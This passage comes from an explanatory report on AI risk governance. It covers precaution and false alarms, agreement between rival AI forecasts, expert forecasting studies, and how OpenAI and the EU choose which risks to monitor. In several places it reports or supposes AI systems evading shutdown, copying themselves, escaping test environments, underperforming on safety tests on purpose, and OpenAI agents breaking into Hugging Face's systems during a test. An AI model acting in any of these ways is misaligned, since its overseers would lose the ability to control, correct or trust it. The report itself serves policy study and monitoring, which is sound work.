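The other three false alarms were an American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 because officials expected a crop disease to return and destroy much of the harvest. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with misses, and that fear of them is misplaced.

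Their evidence does not support such a general conclusion. The list is a sample of accusations, so it can show how often the accusers were wrong. It cannot show the same for regulators, because nobody knows how many precautionary rules there were or how many needless ones the critics missed. The list also cannot be compared with the cases in the 2001 volume, whose editors set out to find missed warnings.

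The answer also depends heavily on the 32 undecided cases. Without them, real risks outnumber false alarms by 28 to 4. If all of them turned out to be harmless and over-regulated, false alarms would outnumber real risks by 36 to 28. That is an extreme assumption, but the undecided group includes genetically modified organisms, and many people would say there is already enough evidence that they are safe. Proving that something is harmless is very hard. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for substances that probably do not cause cancer in humans. Hansen and Tickner ask for strong evidence before they call an alarm false, much as industry does before it calls a danger real.

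Hansen and Tickner's definition also leaves out mistakes like the one over encryption, where the danger was real but the restriction did more harm than good. Only one of their four false alarms, irradiation, involved withholding a technology. The others led to a warning label, a vaccination campaign and a large maize crop. The four cases therefore provide very little evidence about what happens when a government wrongly bans something. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and they published their full list so that others could try.

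### What goes missing from the record

People remember disasters, but they often cannot tell when someone has prevented one. Before 2000, companies and governments spent heavily on fixing software that might misread the new date. Very little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or were mostly unnecessary. Successful and needless precautions can look the same afterwards, so a historian may mistake one for the other.

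Alarms that governments rightly ignored are also easy to forget. Health agencies went on recommending the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine after a small study in 1998 suggested a link with autism, and large studies later found none. Hansen and Tickner exclude this case from their false alarms because no government restricted the vaccine, but it should still count in favour of waiting. The alarm did harm even without regulation, since fewer British parents had their children vaccinated.

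Most of the people who collected these histories already had an argument to make. The California report's case studies cover moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. Its three main histories (the internet, consumer products and energy) are largely about action that came too late, and three shorter ones (pesticides, building codes and seat belts) are about regulation that worked. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worry about government power, mainly chose cases of government overreach. Each set may be accurate, but combining them would not produce a fair sample.

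The costs of the two mistakes are also hard to compare. The European Environment Agency observed in 2001 that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and fall on identifiable people, while the costs of failing to act are more diffuse. Critics of regulation argue that prevention has hidden costs too, because nobody sees the product that was never invented. Both can be true, since a company knows what it spends on complying with a rule, but neither the company nor its customers know what they would have had without it. The value of encryption became obvious partly because the government gave up its controls. If it had kept them, there would have been less online commerce, and the controls might now look prudent.

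Critics argue that the United States stopped ordering nuclear reactors out of fear after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and burned more fossil fuel as a result. Hansen and Tickner reply that orders had already fallen sharply because of high costs and weak demand for electricity, and that radioactive waste was a separate reason for concern. Measuring the harm this fear caused would require knowing how many reactors it stopped by itself and what people burned instead.

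### How long each mistake lasts

Despite these problems, some conclusions hold, including that confident claims of a false alarm deserve suspicion. Hansen and Tickner judged that in at least 28 of the 88 cases, critics had dismissed a real danger, such as the damage to the ozone layer. The way the cases were selected does not weaken this finding much, because the critics chose them.

Some delays in acting have also lasted for generations. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type until 1999. Hansen and Tickner argue that over-regulation, by contrast, "can be quickly caught". Their own cases only partly support this. The swine flu campaign ended within a year, but US regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 and did not begin approving irradiation for other foods until the early 1980s.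 A flu season ends whether or not people are vaccinated, so everyone could see that the epidemic had not arrived. A restriction on a technology has no set end, and people may stop collecting the evidence that would justify lifting it.

The swine flu case also suggests that governments can act early without doing everything at once. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected twelve soldiers in New Jersey. It resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Officials went ahead and vaccinated about 40 million people. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was considerably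 more common among the vaccinated, and the government suspended the programme.

Storing the vaccine would have avoided most of this harm, because officials could have waited to see whether an epidemic began before giving injections that could not be undone. But the head of the Center for Disease Control had good reason to think that distribution would take too long once an epidemic had begun. In the 1957 pandemic, only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before the massive outbreaks started. Hansen and Tickner doubt that Ford's decision was wrong, given what scientists knew at the time and how many people might have died.

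## Who agrees that AI risks should be monitored, and on what exactly?

Cases like the swine flu campaign leave plenty of room for argument about when a government should act, but people argue much less about whether it should monitor risks. Writers with nearly opposite expectations of AI have signed the same list of things that companies should disclose and governments should track. Their agreement seems genuine, but it is mostly about information. In the best study of the question, this agreement did not bring people much closer on how dangerous AI is.

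### Two rival forecasts

In April 2025 two groups published widely read accounts of where AI is heading. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research, after which progress accelerates sharply. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the economy gradually.

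That July, Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini drafted an essay about this, and the others revised it until they felt it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

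The two sides still disagree about almost everything in the more distant future, mainly over "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo's median date for it was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, all two to four years later than their April estimates. Kapoor and Narayanan don't think anyone can build such a system in a laboratory, and think it would need a long period of feedback from real use. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

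All six writers accept that AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world won't be normal at all if strong AGI arrives within a decade. Their agreement about the near term therefore depends partly on when the near term ends.

The six agreed that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match human experts on all the main tests then in use, and perhaps on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with standard supporting software and 99.9% with features that OpenAI had designed (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The forecast was right, or nearly so, at least a few months early.

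The six also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but this no longer looks like a forecast everyone can agree on. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts, including proofs of results that mathematicians had been seeking. The forecast may still hold in some form, because OpenAI warned that manuscripts without a computer-checked proof could contain errors, and mathematics, unlike much of science, needs no laboratory.

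Events have also moved somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*, the faster of the two accounts. Its team estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the pace was about 70% to 90% of the scenario's. At that rate, something the scenario placed 20 months ahead would take 22 to 29 months. The team was assessing its own scenario, but a delay of that size is small compared with the decades between its timeline and Kapoor and Narayanan's.

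### What both sides want to know

In the policy part of the Asterisk essay, the six call for a requirement that developers of the most advanced models disclose their safety measures. They want independent auditors to evaluate models during and at the end of training, and developers to publish detailed reasons for believing that a system is safe. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and "safe harbours" for independent researchers, meaning that a company could not sue or ban somebody for testing its product in good faith. They think governments should employ enough technical experts to track what AI can do and how widely people are using it.

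All six writers agree that rapid AI improvement inside a company would be dangerous if outsiders didn't know about it, and that governments should watch for it. They agree on this despite expecting different outcomes from AI that can do AI research, which OpenAI and Anthropic openly intend to build. *AI 2027* says such AI could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. Kapoor and Narayanan expect other bottlenecks, such as a shortage of real-world data, to prevent that.

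Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to look for something they don't expect, because they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself. They want monitoring as a check on their view, though they expect the view to hold up. Kokotajlo and his colleagues want to know how much time is left.

In the essay, all six also go beyond monitoring and say that nobody should let current AI systems autonomously control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions. That would be substantive regulation, but few governments or companies would openly defend the uses it rules out, so it was probably one of the easier restrictions to agree on.

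### How far the agreement extends

Other groups have called for similar measures. Bommasani and colleagues, in their report for California, recommend requiring companies to publish information about their systems, along with whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation. They also propose a system for reporting "adverse events", which would record harms that appear after release, much as doctors report the side effects of a drug. They call this approach "trust but verify". In July 2025, the scholars who had argued for evidence-based policy before the veto of SB 1047 asked for much the same measures, and for companies to disclose more to the public as well as to governments.

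These lists are not fully independent, and treating the three documents as the work of three separate groups of experts would count some people more than once. Narayanan helped write the Asterisk essay, joined the scholars' call and reviewed a draft of the California report. Yoshua Bengio, who is much more worried about catastrophe, reviewed the same draft. Reviewing a document does not mean endorsing it, but it is useful that people who disagree can work on one text.

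In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, asked 92 experts in AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what the leading AI companies should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit it.

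That is a remarkable level of agreement, but the sample was small and Schuett and colleagues chose whom to ask. People who thought the subject overblown were less likely to be on the list, and perhaps less likely to reply. The statements were also about good practice, so someone could agree that companies should invite auditors and still oppose a law that forced them to.

Governments agree on less. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the expert panel that advised on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The panel gave only technical feedback, and its members did not endorse any particular policy. Their governments have agreed that someone should summarise the evidence, but this commits them to very little.

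### People who reject the list, or want a different one

Some people think that certain AI dangers have too little evidence behind them to justify any policy. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this case in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He called the fear that AI will kill humanity unscientific, arguing that those who hold it offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say how people would know they were getting close to the danger.

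On this view, even monitoring can be a mistake. A government office set up to watch for a danger employs people whose jobs depend on that danger. Requiring a company to report on its "catastrophic risks" every year may make an invented risk sound like an established fact. Small firms would also have to pay for paperwork about harms their products could not cause.

Andreessen's objection is good when nobody can say what to measure, but weaker for risks that researchers can test. They can check whether a model finds flaws in software or helps a novice with dangerous laboratory work, and if models repeatedly failed to do these things, that would count in his favour. His question about how anyone would recognise the danger is fair, but it is hard to see how to answer it without collecting information.

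Other critics object that speculative harms take attention away from present ones. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from what people and companies do with it. They pointed to exploited workers, the theft of creative work and the concentration of power in a few hands. They argued that talk of future superhuman minds distracts from these harms and makes the companies' products sound more impressive than they are.

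They wanted regulation to enforce transparency, including disclosure of training data, so they were not against monitoring. But someone looking for biased decisions or stolen work needs different information from someone looking for a model that could escape human control. For example, a test of whether a chatbot can help make a virus won't show whether an employer's software rejects older applicants.

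Warnings about speculative AI harms could draw attention away from present ones, for example by making the public less worried about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. They showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. In every case, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

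The other possibility is that governments and researchers, with limited time and money, will monitor some risks and neglect others. The experiments provide little evidence about this, but the California report shows how it might happen. Bommasani and colleagues concentrated on the most advanced models because they understood that the governor had asked them to. They left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental effects of data centres, though they acknowledged that these subjects matter. A state that based its monitoring on that report alone would learn more about what new models can do than about who had lost work because of them.

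Some kinds of monitoring would serve both camps. A register of adverse events could record a faked sexual image or a wrongful arrest as easily as an AI agent that escaped its test environment. Access for independent researchers would help those studying discrimination as well as those studying cyberattacks. The two camps disagree more sharply over expensive laboratory tests of rare dangers, which compete for the same specialists and budgets and provide almost none of the information the critics want.

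### An eight-week argument

People who agree on what to watch might eventually agree on how dangerous AI is. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who work with the Forecasting Research Institute, tried to find out what that would take. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people sceptical about catastrophe from AI and 11 worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

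The participants had eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. They read background material, wrote out their reasoning on a private forum and met in pairs for video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

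The median sceptic's estimate of the probability rose from 0.1% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a few weeks before the project began.

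The sceptics and the worried participants seem to disagree more because they find different arguments persuasive than because they misunderstand each other. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, the two groups gave similar accounts of each case. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted theories with many steps. The worried participants gave such theories more weight, and noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had often been fatal for others.

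### What would change their minds

The participants also searched for what Rosenberg and colleagues call "cruxes", events that would change people's estimates if they happened. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and made forecasts about the most promising ones. The table gives some of the results as group medians. "Catastrophe" means an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100.

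| Event by 2030 | How likely (sceptics / worried) | Sceptics' estimate of catastrophe if it happens / if not | Worried group's estimate if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% / 22.8% |
| Superforecasters change their view of the risk | 5% / 30% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Respected safety researchers change their view | 3% / 20% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 6% / 32.4% |
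| AI heavily influences a democratic election | 0.3% / 2% | 1% / 0.1% | 20% / 20.9% |
| Government requires tests before release | 10% / 80% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 21% / 21% |

The first row gives the most reason to hope that monitoring will settle the argument. Theory had not persuaded the sceptics, but a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would have raised their median estimate tenfold. If years of testing found nothing, the worried group would have become a little less worried. Although this was one of the best cruxes in the project, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

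That figure is low partly because it averages over both possible answers, and the sceptics thought the evaluators would most likely find nothing. If the evaluators did find an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, the sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk substantially compared with where it started, but it would still be far below the worried group's.

Two people may also interpret the same warning sign differently. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a worried participant who hears that an AI resisted shutdown may picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a test that it passed on a technicality. Researchers have since recorded AIs evading shutdown and escaping from test environments, and these incidents would fit either picture.

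As the last row shows, the worried group thought it very likely that government would require testing by 2030 and the sceptics thought it unlikely, but neither group's median estimate of catastrophe depended on whether it did. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a new law might make AI safer but also be a sign that something frightening had happened, and the two effects could cancel out in a forecast. Both groups may therefore still have thought testing useful.

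The two groups did not necessarily want different policies. Several sceptics found their own estimates alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another argued that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying calls for the same response as a 25% chance. That is true of measures with small downsides, but a precaution with downsides 5% as bad as the loss would be worth taking at 25% and not at 1%.

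The study involved 22 people, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common either view is. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long been concerned about AI risk, funded the study and recommended many of the worried participants. The debate also took place before most of today's evidence existed.

### Three years later

It is not yet clear whether experts or superforecasters predict AI risk better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with 169 people, in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's near-term questions were known. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, though both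 were sometimes badly wrong about AI. Experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and the public. It introduced the survey in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, both experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. On a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. Most individuals changed their estimates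 very little.

Experts and superforecasters also give similar estimates for large but limited harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, which ended in June 2026, that asked how likely AI is to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as causes.

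People can expect a major AI accident or attack and still be optimistic about AI. In the spring survey, about 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Yet the public was less inclined to expect a major accident or attack. A government seeking support for monitoring can't assume that the people most uneasy about AI worry about the same dangers as experts.

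These results do not show that the sceptics of 2023 have changed their minds, because the panel includes different people and an event that kills 50 is far less severe than extinction. The panel's estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 depend heavily on how fast AI advances. The median expert put the chance at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

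This is more hopeful for monitoring than the 2023 study. An expert who believes those figures should change their estimate considerably by 2030, depending on which case the world resembles. Kapoor, Narayanan and the *AI 2027* writers are similarly working together on measurements that would distinguish their two futures early. But the two cases are extremes. If AI in 2030 is excellent at mathematics but still unreliable at booking a flight, which the six writers consider quite possible, each side may be able to claim that events support its view.

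### From useful to compulsory, public and acted upon

Almost everyone in these documents and surveys agrees that more information about AI would be useful. Fewer agree that the law should compel companies to provide it, though in California at least, compulsory disclosure was easier to agree on than control over the product. Many people who favour transparency opposed SB 1047 because of its other provisions. Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the off switch and kept to duties such as publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents, with protection for whistleblowers. Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047.

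Someone can support a duty to report test results to a government office and still oppose publishing some of them. The Asterisk essay calls for test results and safety incidents to be made public quickly, and the scholars who wrote in July 2025 argued that journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm. But a detailed account of how a model broke into a hospital's computers could also help attackers.

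People agree least about what should happen after a bad result. Experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The forecast doesn't measure support for such a restriction, which many of them may think would be a mistake. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count this as restricting a release because the models were already on the market.

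The joint essay calls for audits but doesn't say what a company or government must do if a model fails one, and its six writers would probably disagree about that. If auditors found that an advanced model was pursuing aims its developers had not intended, Kapoor and Narayanan might add safeguards and keep using it for limited tasks, because they think other controls can help to manage such a system. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen would accept that for a weak model. But they expect those controls to fail for a model approaching strong AGI, so they would have much more reason to want the developer to stop.

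## How is it decided which risks to watch first?

Researchers have described far more possible harms from AI than anyone has the money and specialists to monitor closely, so someone has to choose which to watch first. The usual method is to multiply the probability of each harm by the damage it would do, and start with the largest result. But for many AI risks the probability is a guess, and two reasonable guesses can rank the risks in opposite orders.

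### When the probabilities are guesses

Suppose a government faces three risks from AI. Fraud is nearly certain and does moderate damage. An attack on infrastructure, such as the power grid, is less likely but would do more damage. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it, may be very unlikely but would be disastrous. The numbers are invented, and each probability is a range because nobody knows the true figure.

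| Risk | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Cost of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 90% to 100% | 20 | 18 to 20 | 5 |
| Attack on infrastructure | 5% to 30% | 200 | 10 to 60 | 30 |
| Loss of control | 0.01% to 10% | 10,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 100 |

Fraud has the largest expected loss and loss of control the smallest if the lowest probabilities are right, but the order reverses if the highest are right. Two officials who agree on the damage and the probability ranges could therefore still rank the risks in opposite orders.

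Preventing fraud is an easy decision because it costs 5 and saves at least 18. More research into how likely fraud is would waste money, though the government should still check whether its measures work. Preventing the attack is worthwhile only if its probability is above 15%, and for loss of control the threshold is 1%. Both thresholds fall inside the probability ranges, so better information could change what the government does.

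The risk most in need of prevention may therefore differ from the one most in need of monitoring. Suppose the government thinks the two ends of each range are equally likely, and monitoring would reveal which is right in time to act. Without monitoring, it should pay 100 to prevent loss of control. With monitoring, it would pay 100 half the time and otherwise accept an expected loss of 1, for an average of 50.5. The information is therefore worth 49.5, compared with 10 for the attack and nothing for fraud. A sceptic who gives the high estimate for loss of control only a 1% chance would put its expected loss at about 11, the lowest of the three, but should still be willing to pay up to 9 to find out which estimate is right.

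A government that distrusts probabilities altogether can use minimax regret, which compares the worst mistake each choice could lead to. If it prevents loss of control needlessly, it wastes 99. If it does nothing and the high estimate is right, it loses 900 more than it had to. The equivalent figures for the attack are 20 and 30, so a government using this method would prevent both. The result still depends on guesswork, because preventing loss of control would never be worthwhile if the top of its range were 0.5% instead of 10%. Anyone can also move a risk up the list by imagining a large enough disaster.

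Other choices come before any calculation. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that an organisation decides at the planning stage which impacts to emphasise, whom to consult and how much risk to accept. The invented example reflects such choices, since it includes fraud, leaves out job losses and measures everything in one unit.

### A catalogue and a ranking

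One of the largest lists of AI risks is the AI Risk Repository, for which Peter Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They sorted most of them into 24 categories, including discrimination, loss of privacy, and AI systems that pursue aims of their own. The seventeen scholars who called for evidence-based policy in 2024 included a taxonomy of risks among their milestones, and Casper and colleagues replied that the repository had already provided one. But the repository doesn't rank the risks by importance, and it can include only those that somebody has already described.

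*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) ranks AI risks using a survey of 272 specialists from 37 countries. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

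| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe if nothing new is done | Chance with cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

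The order within this table means very little, because the averages are almost identical. Risks with the same average can also differ greatly in expected harm. For example, a risk that is certain to reach level 3 and a risk with an even chance of level 1 or level 5 both average 3. But level 3 covers up to 99 casualties and level 5 starts at a million deaths, so the second risk would kill far more people on average. This may be why false information scores nearly as high as dangerous capabilities, although participants thought it much less likely to cause a catastrophe.

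Another difficulty is that a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion count as the same level of harm. US government departments commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that rate, a million deaths would be a hundred times worse than losing $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions at each level might not be equivalent, and that some participants may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. Two specialists could therefore both give catastrophe a 20% chance when one has mass death in mind and the other expensive computer crime.

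Ranking the risks by the last column would give different priorities. Even assuming cost-effective measures were in place, participants gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe and inequality and unemployment 11%, though neither is in the top five for severity. A government looking for dangers that would persist despite its efforts might watch these two closely. One looking for quick improvements might start with competition between developers, where the estimate fell by about ten percentage points. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so each participant may have imagined different ones, and nobody estimated what they would cost or whether they would work.

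The panel was also not neutral. Some of its members had nominated themselves, 79% were from Europe or North America, and each rated only the risks they specialised in. A specialist in AI-enabled weapons may know the subject best, but may also have entered the field because it seemed alarming. When all members could choose three concerns from the whole list, excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth, compared with 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, which is only partly reassuring, because an estimate of 20% could still be ten times too high.

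The main results exclude possible harm to AI systems themselves, because the scale covered only harm to people and institutions and participants found the scale hard to adapt. It probably also undercounts harm to animals.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI uses a stricter test to decide what to measure in its new models. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a danger most closely if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for the AI capability to cause the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of 2021. Its effects must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

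OpenAI's criteria require a believable route to the harm but no estimate of its probability, so OpenAI doesn't have to defend a number that nobody can check. The disadvantage is that the criteria determine which dangers qualify but don't rank the qualifying ones by how much attention they deserve.

Three dangers qualified in April 2025: help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that accelerates AI research, including work on itself. OpenAI put five others in a second group for further research: nuclear and radiological weapons, AI that can copy itself and resist shutdown, AI that deliberately underperforms in safety tests, AI that can act for long periods without human direction, and AI that can undermine safeguards.

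Of the three invented risks, an attack on infrastructure would qualify most easily. Fraud probably wouldn't qualify, since a bank can often repay a victim. Loss of control is harder to classify. OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly because it could threaten human control, but it didn't think its account of how self-copying AI would cause harm was developed enough to justify tracking that risk.

Requiring a danger to be measurable makes sense when deciding whether to release a model, because a company can't tell whether a model has crossed a line it can't measure. The requirement makes less sense when choosing what to look for, since a danger may be hard to measure because nobody has studied it enough. The research group partly solves this problem, but only if OpenAI does the research.

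The criteria also exclude most slow harms. Discrimination and job losses build up over years, and governments can at least partly remedy them. Concentration of power, which Saeri's panel ranked among the most severe risks, would be hard to measure before a release. Assessing it would also require OpenAI to judge whether its own success endangered others.

OpenAI's own staff make these decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the company's account of how each danger could cause harm and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject these recommendations, and a committee of the board provides oversight. The company may consult outside experts and the US government, but they have no vote.

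The first version of OpenAI's list, published in 2023, also tracked persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do. OpenAI dropped that category in 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through other rules, such as limits on political campaigning. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the revised framework's clearer risk categories, while others voiced concerns.

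In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The breach combined cyberattacks, a danger OpenAI tracked, with long periods of action without human direction, a danger it was still studying. OpenAI had warned about this combination in its 2025 framework, noting that a model with both abilities might get around the barriers used to contain it and make every other risk harder to monitor. A list that treats dangers separately can therefore give too little attention to how they interact, even if each entry is accurate.

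In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September, OpenAI placed a model at the highest level of cyber danger for the first time, according to its *Path to Astra*.

### The European list

In the European Union, the law partly determines which risks companies look for. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale risks that come from the models' advanced capabilities and can spread widely through the products built on them. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies, academics and campaign groups.

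The code names four risks that every developer following it must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, starting from broad kinds of harm, such as harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They then consider what they know about the model, including past incidents and information from the EU's AI Office, and assess any risk that fits the legal definition.

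This process is more open than OpenAI's because a risk does not have to be measurable to get onto the list. But the developer is the first to judge whether an additional risk qualifies, and it has little reason to find one, since each new risk means more work. The regulator can challenge the result if it knows enough about the model to notice what is missing.

Early drafts of the code also named large-scale discrimination. The final version leaves it to the general process, so a developer has to consider it but may decide that it doesn't qualify. The AI Act covers some discrimination elsewhere, such as in its rules on hiring software. Still, a developer can overlook a risk much more easily when the code doesn't name it.

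OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion three months before the European code required developers to assess harmful manipulation. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company's practices fit the code and Californian law, has entries for manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company therefore has one list of risks based on its own criteria and another shaped by law.

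Any fixed list may also change how companies behave. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies adapt to the categories regulators use, and that harm can move to areas nobody monitors. A company might split a product into parts so that none counts as high-risk, or a harmless model might become dangerous when another company builds it into a larger system. Paz presents this as a general feature of complex systems and offers no detailed case from AI, so it is hard to know how common the problem is. But the possibility is a good reason to record harms that fit no existing category, and to check whether a fall in one kind of harm coincides with a rise in another.

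### Looking for the most informative signs

After choosing a risk, people still have to decide which signs of it to watch. Forecasters can ask what would change their estimates, even where nobody can estimate a probability reliably. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a method for doing this, called "conditional trees".

The researchers interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters, and asked them which earlier events would most change their view of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Each event becomes a branch of a tree, with one estimate of extinction risk if it happens and another if it doesn't. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how much each would change their forecasts.

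Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 4%. One sign has an even chance of appearing and would move the estimate to 4.5% if it did and 3.5% if it didn't, an average change of half a percentage point. Another sign has only a 10% chance of appearing, but would raise the estimate to 22% if it did and lower it to 2% if it didn't, an average change of 3.6 points. The second sign is much more informative, even though it probably won't appear.

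The institute found that its questions about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. That is encouraging, but the platform questions were a fairly weak comparison because they weren't written to help predict extinction. The score measures how much forecasters expect to change their minds, and nobody can yet check whether those changes would be correct. Because the researchers asked only about extinction, their questions are of little use for finding early signs of fraud or discrimination.

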